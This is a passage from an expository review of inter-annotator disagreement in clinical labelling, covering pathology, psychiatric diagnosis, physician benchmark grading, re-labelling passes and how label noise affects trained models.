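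El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, tested how far discussion can resolve disagreement. They gave 13 British and Irish specialists ten biopsies that a local group had failed to settle and asked whether each showed atypia. In Britain, a woman whose biopsy shows flat epithelial atypia, the kind in question, has a further procedure and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years, while a woman without atypia returns to routine screening.

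The specialists initially agreed on 64.1% of comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22. They then discussed the features of each slide in two online meetings and judged the slides again. El Sheikh and colleagues report that agreement rose to 77.2%. Calculated from the votes they list for each slide, the rise is smaller, from about 65% of pairs to about 73%, and only nine to 11 of the 13 specialists voted in the second round. The number of unanimous slides rose from two to four, but one slide went from a 7–6 split to a 5–4 split. On another, a 10–3 vote for atypia became a 6–3 vote against it, so at least three specialists changed their minds. There was no correct answer to show whether the new label was better.

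The meetings also revealed that the specialists defined atypia differently. Some counted loss of polarity, where cells no longer line up in an orderly direction, as a sign of atypia, and others counted it as a sign against. A codebook can fix that. El Sheikh and colleagues mention one earlier study with excellent agreement, in which participants received written criteria, tutorials and an instruction to label doubtful slides "not atypical". The instruction probably accounted for much of the agreement, and it would raise agreement even if nobody saw the slides any more clearly. In another study, 23 pathologists with predefined criteria reached a kappa of only 0.35 on a related form of atypia.

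### Two interviews with one patient

Psychiatric diagnosis adds another difficulty, because a patient can give two doctors different information. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned patients at 11 academic centres to two clinicians to test the fifth edition of the DSM. Each clinician interviewed the patient on a separate occasion in the usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then completed a checklist of criteria.

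Agreement between clinicians varied widely, with a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depressive disorder in adults. A proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of about zero. Of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough results, nine had a kappa below 0.40. The criteria for depression were the same as in the previous edition, so changes to them cannot explain its low kappa.

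Clinicians using the same definition also agreed much more at some sites than at others. For mild neurocognitive disorder, the kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. For depression, it ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. Every site used the same manual, so the differences must come from the patients, the clinicians, the way they worked, or chance.

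David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that clinicians disagreed partly because symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks and the trials required two separate interviews. If a patient felt better by the second interview, both clinicians may have been right about what they saw. Some earlier trials had two clinicians rate one videotaped interview, which raises agreement because both have the same information. Annotators who label a stored record are in a similar position, so their agreement will look better than that of the clinicians who created the record, and measuring it will not detect whatever the first interview missed.

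Regier and colleagues put more weight on overlapping disorders. Suppose a patient meets the criteria for four conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder. A thorough clinician lists all four, while a colleague decides that post-traumatic stress disorder accounts for all the symptoms. They disagree on the other three, even though they may have heard the same story. A rule could prevent this. DSM-III, published in 1980, had one that ranked disorders so that a higher one excluded those below it. Research then found that a strict ranking discarded a great deal of useful clinical information, and later editions dropped many of the exclusions.

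Standardising the questions as well as the criteria may help. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports on a 2026 review of 46 studies with 8,146 participants. The review found a pooled kappa of 0.69 between repeated standardised interviews, so some disagreement remains even when the questions are standardised. The studies varied greatly and covered a different mix of patients from the DSM-5 trials, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.28 does not show how much standardised questions help.

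Clear criteria help more when whole groups of doctors use a word differently. Boberg and colleagues describe the US–UK diagnostic project of about fifty years ago, in which American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. This consistent difference suggests that the two groups had different concepts of the disorders, since accidental errors would have affected both groups alike. The result pushed the profession towards explicit criteria, although Boberg and colleagues note that criteria and structured interviews had mixed effects on agreement in studies before DSM-III.

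### Whether a value is at stake

Clinicians can accept every fact in a record and still want different things for the patient. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 cases, written with the help of a language model, that each have two medically defensible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want intensive care to continue, but some staff think the procedures are out of proportion to the likely benefit.

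The researchers labelled each recommendation "promotes", "violates" or "neutral" for each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fair treatment across patients). To test these labels, eight physicians annotated the cases again, two or three to a case, without seeing the original labels or one another's. They agreed on 59.0% of comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.527.

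Of the disagreements, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels, and 17% were between "promotes" and "violates". The physicians mostly disagreed about whether a recommendation involved a value at all. The codebook defined "neutral" as a choice that "does not meaningfully engage" the value, but did not say how much engagement counts as meaningful. This is a problem of wording and thresholds more than of conflicting ethics, much like "possibly infection" in an X-ray report. A rule such as "label autonomy only if the case states the patient's or family's wishes" would probably resolve some of the disputes. The eight physicians had also helped to build or approve the original cases, so newcomers to the scheme might agree even less.

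A separate panel of 25 physicians provides better evidence of differing values, because they all had the same facts and chose between the same two clear recommendations in each case. They agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither recommendation won more than 70% of the votes. Chandak and colleagues deliberately selected cases with no obvious answer, so the result doesn't show how often clinicians disagree over values in ordinary records. But some everyday labels also depend on values. "Ready for discharge" depends partly on how a doctor weighs the patient's risk of relapse against the next patient's need for the bed, and no definition of "ready" will settle that for everyone.

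### How much clearer wording could remove

The largest study of how much each cause contributes to disagreement uses HealthBench, an OpenAI dataset for testing how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation, a chatbot's response and a written criterion, and labelled the criterion "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

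They first asked why labels vary. Differences in how lenient physicians are accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the other 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as inconsistent judgement from case to case, but that goes too far, because labels should also vary with the quality of the chatbot's response.

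The same data allow a rough correction. With yes-or-no labels, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the share of pairs who disagree. That share was about 22%, so this variance is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Roughly 60% of the variation in labels therefore comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. This is still far more than the 2.4% that comes from differences in leniency, so replacing a few harsh or generous annotators would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

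They then looked for features that predict which cases will split physicians. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. The medical specialty of the question made little difference. A program that used the full text of the conversation, response and criterion did no better than guessing. The most informative feature was a set of tags from a separate exercise, in which physicians recorded the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

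| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of dispute compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, for cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, for cases with no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives the ratio of 2.55. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians can agree that a question has no firm answer and that a good response should admit it. This result may not carry over to labels that require a diagnosis, since disagreement about the breast biopsies was greatest where the tissue was hardest to classify.

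The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but clearer information could still prevent many disputes. The 3.4% measures how well the tags predict whether physicians will disagree on a particular case. The table gives a better idea of how many disputes would disappear if the ambiguity did. About 1,640 of its 8,526 cases were disputed. If the 3,420 ambiguous cases had the same dispute rate as the clear ones, there would be about 500 fewer disputes, a reduction of about 30%.

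Even that estimate of what shared terms could do is optimistic, because it assumes that the ambiguity caused the extra disputes, when ambiguous conversations may also be harder in other ways. The tag describes ambiguity in the conversations rather than in the labels, and it combines ambiguous phrasing with missing context, though a codebook cannot supply facts that a patient never mentioned. A separate, weaker result concerns the wording of the criteria. Criteria that called for a value judgement led to more disputes than factual ones, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

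A physician who had their own stable reading of a criterion would lean consistently in one direction when applying it. Borgohain and Mariathas tested for such leans, which accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance attributed to criteria, while the 81.8% did not change. On these figures, stable personal definitions account for perhaps 8% of the variance in labels, compared with about 60% for all disagreement on the same case. Agreeing on terms would be worthwhile, but most of the disputes would probably remain.

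HealthBench, however, is a poor guide to labelling problems between clinicians and engineers. Its physicians all received the same written criteria and chose between two labels, so the dataset has no merged categories or second taxonomy. A team with two lists of labels has more to gain from agreeing on terms than these physicians had.

The data also cannot separate slips from differences of judgement, because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. If many physicians would contradict themselves, as pathologists do over atypia, much of the disagreement would remain under any codebook. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained remainder, but they take this range from the pathology result because they have no repeat labels. They therefore rank a test of physicians' self-consistency as the most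 urgent next study.

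## What each round of re-labelling does to the data

Someone eventually has to edit the records that clinicians disagreed about. Participants in the speech-therapy interviews warned that each round of re-labelling risks adding new inconsistencies, but nobody on those projects counted any. Several annotation teams have published figures from their own rounds, and some simple arithmetic on these figures helps show when the warning is right.

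### What starts a pass

A round of re-labelling often starts because a team has changed its codebook, and the work required depends on the change. If the team merges two categories, a computer can convert every old label without anyone rereading a record. If it splits a category, the old labels do not contain the new distinction, so somebody has to reread every record in that category. If it rewrites a definition, most old labels are still right, but the team may not know which ones are wrong until somebody checks them.

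*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists seven such changes. Two doctors marked symptoms, tests, body parts and other items in 317 research abstracts on prion diseases, which are rare and fatal brain diseases. While the team was still refining the guidelines, each doctor worked alone on some of the abstracts, one labelling 151 and the other 96. The table gives four of the changes, and its last column is an estimate of what it would take to update the labels in older abstracts to match.

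| Early practice | Final rule | Work on older abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| "Heidenhain variant" had no label | It counts as sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | A text search finds every case |
| FLAIR and other MRI settings counted as imaging tests | They count as imaging sequences | A text search finds nearly every case |
| "Died" and "death" had no label | They count as complications | A text search, then a person reads each result |
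| Annotators divided phrases such as "12 months after onset of symptoms" inconsistently | "12 months" is a duration and "onset of symptoms" is a time point | A person rereads every expression of time |

Both doctors then independently labelled 70 more abstracts, settled their differences and applied the decisions to the first 247. That was the right thing to do, but the team had not kept separate copies of each doctor's earlier labels, so readers cannot tell from the published data how many labels changed or whether one doctor's abstracts needed more correction than the other's.

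A surprising model error can also prompt a round of re-labelling. Engineers look at the records where the model's output and the label differ, and sometimes find that the label is wrong.

Annotators also revise labels without being asked. The intensive-care clinicians who marked ventilator weaning on paper kept returning to their own marks. Wac and colleagues concluded that people see the data differently once a label is on top of it, and they want annotation software to make corrections easy and to record who made each label and how confident that person was. An annotator whose reading has changed slightly by the fifth patient may not go back to the first, so the definition can shift a little even when one person labels everything in a single sitting.

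### The records that keep the old meaning

Suppose a team has labelled 1,000 chest X-ray reports, marking a report "pneumonia" only if the radiologist named the illness. It now decides to include reports that describe an appearance consistent with pneumonia. The two definitions give different labels for 150 of the reports (15%). The team has time to redo 400 reports and picks them at random. To isolate the effect of the new definition, assume that everyone applies both definitions perfectly.

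About 15% of the 400 reports, or 60, get a new label. Of the other 600, 90 have labels that still follow the old definition.

The pass corrected 60 of the 150 labels that were wrong under the new definition, but it also made the data less consistent. Before the pass, any two reports with the same wording had the same label. Now 60 of the affected reports follow the new definition and 90 follow the old one, so two of them picked at random will follow different definitions about 48% of the time.

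It also matters which 400 reports the team redoes. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 reports come from Hospital A and 600 from Hospital B, and 20% of the reports from each were labelled "pneumonia" at the start. The new definition is wider, so every changed label goes from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Redoing all of Hospital A's reports may be convenient because the annotators work there.

| | Before the pass | 400 redone at random | All 400 from Hospital A redone |
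|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, labelled pneumonia | 80 of 400 (20%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Hospital B, labelled pneumonia | 120 of 600 (20%) | 156 of 600 (26%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Labels that conflict with the new definition | 150 | 90 | 90 |

Both passes leave 90 old-style labels. After the random pass, the two hospitals still look alike. After the other pass, pneumonia appears to be 75% more common at Hospital A, although the patients have not changed. Someone who has only the finished labels cannot tell this from a real difference between the hospitals, and a model may learn to treat signs of Hospital A as signs of pneumonia.

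The team could do better by searching for the reports that the new definition affects. These describe a suspicious appearance without naming pneumonia, so words such as "consolidation" and "infiltrate" should find most of them. If the search returned 250 reports, including 135 of the 150 affected ones, the team would re-label 250 reports instead of 400 and leave 15 old-style labels instead of 90.

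### When a second label is better than the first

Real annotators make mistakes, so a pass can also replace right labels with wrong ones. Let *n* be the number of records that a team selects for re-labelling. Let *p* be the share of those records whose existing labels are right, by the definition the team now wants, and *q* the share that the re-labeller gets right. The number of right labels goes from *np* to *nq*, so

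gain in right labels = *n* × (*q* − *p*)

The pass helps only if *q* is greater than *p*, meaning that the re-labeller is right more often than the existing labels on the selected records. Even a good re-labeller can therefore do harm if the team selects records whose existing labels are more accurate than the new ones would be, as the table shows for a pass over 400 records.

| Records selected | Existing labels right | Re-labeller right | Change in right labels |
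|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample from a good dataset | 95% (380) | 90% (360) | −20 |
| Records with suspicious labels | 60% (240) | 90% (360) | +120 |
| Records with suspicious labels that are also hard to judge | 60% (240) | 55% (220) | −20 |

This is the argument for selective re-labelling, in which a team redoes only the records whose labels are probably wrong. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that labels often look suspicious because the record is difficult, and the new annotator will find it difficult too.

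The condition also applies to the 400 X-ray reports. By the new definition, 85% of their old labels are right before anyone re-reads the reports. A re-labeller who applies the new definition correctly only 80% of the time would reduce the number of right labels from 340 to 320.

A re-labelling pass can also change many labels without making them more accurate overall. Suppose the label is yes or no, and two annotators are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If the second annotator's labels replace the first's, 32% of the labels change, but accuracy stays at 80%. A team may mistake these changes for an improvement. If it overwrites the old labels, it also loses the evidence that these records are disputed.

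### Brain tumour margins read twice

In *A Data-Centric Framework for Intraoperative Fluorescence Lifetime Imaging for Glioma Surgical Guidance*, Anbunesan, Hassan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this condition by sending both suspicious and apparently sound labels back to the person who made them. Surgeons who remove a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, need to know how far its cells have spread into the surrounding tissue. The researchers' instrument shines laser pulses on the tissue and measures how its glow fades. They scanned 192 small areas, called margins, in 31 patients, and surgeons took a biopsy from each margin. One neuropathologist sorted the biopsies into seven classes of tumour-cell density, from absent to high. Each scan had several hundred measuring points, which all received the margin's label.

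The researchers first re-labelled the data without a pathologist. Their best model matched the seven-class labels only 43.9% of the time, so they merged neighbouring classes into low, moderate and high. Accuracy rose to about 83%, and was similar when they regrouped the seven classes without retraining the model. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer counting a confusion between, say, "very low" and "low" as an error.

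They then used confident learning, which looks for records where a trained model confidently predicts a different label from the one attached. They flagged margins where this happened at more than 70% of points and used margins where it happened at fewer than 30% as controls. The same neuropathologist regraded 12 flagged margins and 11 controls without seeing the model's predictions or relying on the original grades.

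| | Flagged margins | Control margins |
|---|---|---|
| Margins regraded | 12 | 11 |
| Labels changed | 6 | 4 |
| Three-class accuracy with the old labels | 60.37% | 91.97% |
| Three-class accuracy with the new labels | 69.96% | 86.52% |

Anbunesan and colleagues conclude that the flags find labels worth reviewing, and that re-labelling sound data can do harm. This is what the condition predicts. But "accuracy" here is the share of points at which the label matched the model's original prediction. They did not compare either set of labels with an outside reference, so they measured neither *p* nor *q*.

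The pattern could have appeared even if the new labels were no better than the old ones. The researchers chose the flagged margins because their labels matched the model badly, and the controls because theirs matched it well. If the pathologist relabelled the margins and just made different mistakes, the match would tend to improve in the flagged group and worsen among the controls. Real errors in the flagged labels would produce the same pattern, so the study's results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

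The sample is also very small. If the pathologist had been equally likely to change a label in either group, there would be about a 41% chance of six or more of the ten changes falling in the flagged group. The accuracy figures count points, and all the points in a margin change label together. The rise in the flagged group amounts to about 690 points, and an average margin has about 600, so one or two margins could account for the whole rise.

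The changes do give the flags some support, because most changes to the controls were among the lowest densities, which matter little to a surgeon, while the changes to flagged margins included moderate and high densities. Anbunesan and colleagues propose that several pathologists grade the samples in future studies. Their consensus could serve as the outside reference for both the old and the new labels.

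The study is better evidence of how unreliable one expert's labels can be. The pathologist changed the labels of 10 of the 23 margins on the seven-class scale. If each margin has one correct class, at least one of the two labels is wrong wherever they differ, so at least 10 of the 46 labels (22%) were wrong. When the same person provides both the old and the new labels, there is no general reason to expect *q* to be higher than *p*, and any gain has to come from choosing the right records.

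### Easier records, and what a selective pass misses

One person's repeat labels can be much more consistent when the text being labelled states the answer. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* (Jo, Park and Sim, 2026), an experienced physician labelled written reports of CT scans taken after cancer surgery. The physician marked each report positive, negative or uncertain for the cancer's return (recurrence) and for its spread (metastasis), and asked a radiologist about hard cases. Labels from the first two review cycles matched 96.88% of the time for recurrence and 93.80% for metastasis. Without the uncertain reports, they matched 99.42% and 97.46% of the time, so much of the physician's inconsistency involved the "uncertain" label.

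The project covered 288,076 reports, and the physician reviewed about 2,000 or fewer in each of three cycles. In the first two, the physician saw only reports that software had classed as positive or uncertain. This saved time because most reports were negative, but the physician could not correct positive reports that the software had classed as negative. A radiologist later checked groups of reports that the team had assumed to be negative. For recurrence, 1 of 486 was positive. For metastasis, 19 of 953 were positive and another 4 were uncertain. The error rate for metastasis was only about 2%, but these errors were all missed cancers, and more cycles with the same selection rule would not have found them. The third cycle included reports that the software had classed as negative.

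### When the model points to the records

Model predictions played a larger part in a study of neurofibrillary tangles, the clumps of protein inside nerve cells that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. For *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations* (Ghandian, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2026), a trainee marked 1,476 mature tangles on images of brain tissue in an estimated 33 hours. A model trained on these marks also highlighted many objects that the trainee had not marked, and on a closer look many of them seemed to meet the written definition.

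An expert then reviewed the images. Each image was shown as two copies side by side, one plain and one with colours marking where the model and the trainee agreed and disagreed. To save time, the expert concentrated on objects that only the model had marked. In 82 minutes the expert added 280 tangle labels, an increase of 19%, and removed none.

This round of re-labelling probably met the condition for being useful, because the new annotator knew more than the first and the team had reason to think that these particular labels were wrong. The expert found real omissions at a small fraction of the original cost.

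But the procedure also pulls the labels towards the model's predictions. The expert could see these predictions, which may have influenced the expert's decision in some doubtful cases. The expert could only add tangles, and only where the model had predicted one that the trainee had missed. If both had missed a tangle, nothing drew the expert's attention to it, and if the trainee had marked something that was not a tangle, the mark stayed.

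Ghandian and colleagues conclude that the trainee missed nearly 20% of the tangles. The 280 added marks are 19% of the original 1,476 but only 16% of the new total of 1,756. Even the 16% is uncertain, because the expert did not search systematically for tangles that both the trainee and the model had missed.

The model's F1 score, which measures how well the areas it marks overlap with the labelled ones, rose from 0.49 to 0.53 after retraining. The confidence intervals, 0.44 to 0.54 and 0.45 to 0.61, overlap heavily. The expert had also re-annotated the test images, so the two scores were measured against different labels, and some of the rise may have come from the new test labels matching the model's output more closely.

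Anbunesan and colleagues had a small sample, but they used two safeguards that would have helped here. Their pathologist could not see the model's predictions and also regraded margins that the model had not flagged. Having an expert review unmarked images, including some regions where the model had found nothing, would take longer, but it would let the team estimate how many tangles everyone had missed.

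### Reviewing every label

Some teams review every label instead of a selected few. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) pairs 134 patient questions with excerpts from hospital records. Annotators labelled each of 3,450 sentences as "essential" to the answer, "supplementary" or "not relevant". Clinicians hired for the project then reviewed the labels, and Demner-Fushman, who had helped make them, reviewed the result.

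The clinicians kept 77.1% of the labels and Demner-Fushman kept 84.7% of the revised ones, according to the published percentages. But the published counts, 2,653 and 2,874 of 3,450, give 76.9% and 83.3%.

The rise may not mean that the labels were settling down, because the changes tended in one direction. In both reviews the most common edit was from "essential" to "supplementary", with 318 such changes in the first and 323 in the second. If the reviewers had only been correcting slips, the changes would probably have been more mixed. It seems more likely that they were applying a stricter idea of "essential". One possible reason is that the hired clinicians also had to write an answer of about 75 words, and may have judged fewer sentences indispensable after doing so.

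The reviewers worked one after another on the same labels, so the final label on a disputed sentence is the last reviewer's opinion. Demner-Fushman may have been right each time, but 84.7% measures how much of the clinicians' work one person accepted, not how often independent annotators would agree.

### Refining the guidelines first

A team can avoid most re-labelling if it settles its definitions on a small sample. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) used 2,040 summaries that Scottish hospitals wrote when older patients went home. A junior doctor and a geriatrician marked mentions of 12 conditions, such as falls, delirium and frailty, and noted whether each was current, past, suspected or ruled out.

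Both doctors first labelled the same 50 summaries, discussed every inconsistency and added clarifications and examples to the guidelines. Their agreement on the detailed labels was 0.630. This is also an F1 score, calculated here as twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number the two doctors attached. When they later labelled another 409 summaries under the revised guidelines, agreement was 0.721. For the 12 conditions without the details, it rose from 0.762 to 0.823.

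Guellil and colleagues plausibly credit the refined guidelines for the 0.091 rise in agreement, but the two scores come from different documents, and the doctors had also gained practice and discussed their differences. Leaving out the details raised agreement on the 409 summaries by slightly more, 0.102.

The order of work is the most useful part of the example, because only 50 of the 2,040 summaries (about 2%) were labelled before the revision. Any shift in definitions between old and new labels therefore affected little of the data. The weakness is that the junior doctor alone labelled the summaries used for training, so there are no second labels to check whether that doctor's interpretation drifted over more than 1,500 documents.

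### When clearer guidelines do not help

Experts can still disagree widely after several rounds of refinement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit over three rounds. For each claim, they read ten summaries of clinical trials and decided whether these supported or refuted it. Between rounds, the researchers held discussions with the experts, four hours in total. The researchers clarified the label definitions for the second round, but agreement stayed low. For the third, they clarified the guidelines again, removed claims that no trial could test, improved the search for trials, and stated which patients, treatment and outcome each claim was about.

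In the final round, kappa was 0.124 for whether the trials supported the claim and −0.184 for whether the experts' own knowledge did. Both figures come from only five claims, and the first exaggerates the disagreement about the trials. Of the 25 judgements about the trials, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts chose this label for three of the claims. At least 68% of the pairs of judgements on the same claim therefore matched, and kappa is low partly because one label was so common. But on the other two claims, five judgements were "no relevant abstracts" and five were something else, so the experts disagreed even about whether there was any relevant evidence.

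The discussions showed why the guidelines had not solved the problem. One person had written that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts could not agree on whether this meant easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods. No definition of "supports" can settle that, because the claim itself is ambiguous. Experts also differed on how serious an inaccuracy was. If pineapple juice helps the sinuses but works slowly, one expert might call the claim slightly wrong and another might call it misleading. The experts often accepted one another's written explanations but still chose different labels. For such records, another pass would mostly replace one defensible answer with another. The condition for a useful pass cannot be applied to them, because *p* and *q* are defined only when there is a right label.

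### When the warning holds

Re-labelling does not always make data less consistent, so the interview participants' warning is too broad if they meant that every pass does. A computer can merge two categories without causing any definition shift, and a team that revises its codebook after 50 documents has little to redo.

The warning holds when a team redoes part of its data under a new definition and does not record which labels are new. In the example of 1,000 X-ray reports, 90 old-style labels would then be hidden among 910 sound ones. If the team recorded the date, annotator and codebook version for every label, it could find the 600 reports it had not redone and either relabel them later or leave them out. Wac and colleagues propose recording who made each label, which would provide part of this information.

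It also holds when the re-labeller is no more reliable than the existing labels, which can happen when experts do not share terms. Suppose an engineer asks a clinician to redo the X-ray reports but does not explain the new definition clearly, and the clinician carefully applies the old one. The clinician's labels will be consistent, but only 85% will be right by the new definition, the same as before. If the clinician has yet another definition in mind, the labels may get worse, and both people will believe that the pass went well.

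A team can test for this before it starts by drawing 100 records at random from those it plans to re-label, having a panel agree on the right labels, and comparing these with both the old labels and the re-labeller's blind attempts. If the old labels are right on 70 records and the re-labeller on 90, re-labelling is worth doing. If the scores are 84 and 86, the difference could easily be luck. None of these teams published such a comparison, so no one has measured how often re-labelling makes clinical data worse.

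## How inconsistent labels change a trained model

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different models. Random mistakes by annotators partly cancel out during training, so the model can end up more accurate than its training labels. But when annotators use a different definition, their mistakes all fall on the same kind of record, and the model learns that definition.

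### Random slips

If a share *p* of X-ray reports with similar wording should have the label "pneumonia", a well-trained model outputs a number close to *p* for those reports. Software then turns the number into an answer, usually "pneumonia" if it is above 0.5.

Now suppose that each label flips to its opposite with probability *e*, whatever the report contains. The reports labelled "pneumonia" are then those that should have the label and did not flip, plus those that should not have it and did:

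learned probability = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use this formula to explain why some models tolerate random errors. If *p* is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever *e* is. As long as *e* is below one half, every other *p* stays on the same side of 0.5, so the model becomes less confident but its answers do not change.

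Label errors cancel only if labels flip equally often in both directions. If annotators miss 30% of pneumonia cases but never label pneumonia where there is none, the model learns a probability of 0.7*p* instead of the true probability *p*. The table compares the two kinds of error.

| True share with pneumonia (*p*) | Output if 20% of all labels flip | Output if annotators miss 30% of pneumonia |
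|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

With one-sided slips, the model answers "pneumonia" only when *p* is above about 0.71, so it does not give that answer for reports with a 70% chance of pneumonia. Even accidental mistakes can move this threshold if they mostly go one way.

Lower confidence can also do harm by itself, because hospitals often act on risks well below 50%. Suppose a ward wants an alert for every patient whose risk is at least 20%. If 20% of labels flip, the model's lowest possible output is 20%, and every patient sets off the alert. An engineer who knows *e* can reverse the formula and recover *p*, but few teams know *e*.

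The argument also assumes plenty of data and a flexible model. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap between a group of reports at 0.60 and the 0.50 threshold shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many records. Linear models, which add up weighted measurements and are common in medicine, can fail much worse. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof that, for some datasets, any amount of random flipping can make a linear model trained in the usual ways no better than guessing. They show that strongly restricting the size of the weights prevents this worst case.

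For neural networks, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes the same theoretical limit of half the labels being wrong when there are two possible labels. It also cites a proof for an actual small network, which guarantees robustness only if at most a quarter of the labels are wrong and training stops early. Stopping early helps because networks tend to learn the common pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later.

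### Good averages and unlucky patients

A model can be accurate on average despite random errors in its training labels and still be wrong about particular people, and nobody can tell which ones from the labels. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". In one of their examples, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but any of the 91% of patients with a negative result could be someone the test missed.

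Nagaraj and colleagues prove that training methods designed to handle label noise do not remove this uncertainty. They propose generating many plausible corrected versions of the dataset, training a model on each, and flagging the patients for whom the models are most often wrong. The method needs an estimate of how often labels flip and assumes each label is more likely to be right than wrong. If a whole group of records follows another definition, most of its labels may be wrong, which would violate this assumption.

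### A boundary in a different place

In the re-labelling example, a wider definition of "pneumonia" changed the right label for 150 of 1,000 X-ray reports. Suppose the wording of a report fully determines its right label, and the model has enough examples to learn how often each kind of wording is labelled "pneumonia".

| How the team labelled the 1,000 reports | Labels wrong by the new definition | Output for the 150 disputed reports | Wrong answers on new reports |
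|---|---|---|---|
| New definition, with 15% of labels flipped at random | 150 | 0.85 | None |
| Old definition throughout | 150 | 0 | 15% |
| Old definition, then 400 random reports redone | 90 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Old definition, then 600 random reports redone | 60 | 0.60 | None |

The top two rows have the same number of wrong labels. Random flips lower the model's confidence but cause no wrong answers, whereas the old definition makes the model give the wrong answer, with full confidence, for every report of the disputed kind.

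The other rows show what happens when a definition changes partway through a project. Re-labelling 400 reports corrects 60 labels and raises the model's output for the disputed reports to 0.40, which is still below the threshold, so no answers change. Once more than half of the disputed reports have the new label, all the answers change at once. A team that judges a re-labelling pass only by the model's accuracy could therefore conclude that the work was pointless and stop just before the answers would have changed.

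If the team relabels only the reports from Hospital A, a model that can tell the hospitals apart, for example by their radiologists' typical phrasing, learns the new definition for Hospital A and the old one for the other hospital.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can test this reasoning by deliberately changing some good labels to wrong ones and training a model on the result. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using a model that chooses from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. The data were not clinical, and language models had written all the messages and labels. The researchers trained the model on 2,818 messages and always tested it on the same 1,065, whose labels they did not change. Without added errors, the model got 86.9% right.

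| Errors added to the training labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% replaced with a random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% replaced with a random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% replaced with a random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% replaced with the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

Replacing labels with plausible alternatives did more than twice as much damage as replacing the same number with random ones. Clinicians' errors resemble the plausible replacements, since most disagreements over breast biopsies were between neighbouring categories. As the formula also predicted, the model's confidence fell below its accuracy in every run with added errors. However, Khan and Misri ran each condition only once. They also chose the plausible alternatives from earlier models' mistakes on the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage.

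Results for medical images are similar but less clear-cut. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) added artificial errors to outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans. Their models were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors, which have no consistent direction, but sensitive to biased ones. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* found that models classifying tissue images could tolerate about 10% mislabelled samples in tasks with two possible labels and about 20% in tasks with more. Both figures are far below the theoretical limit of one half, as one would expect with limited data.

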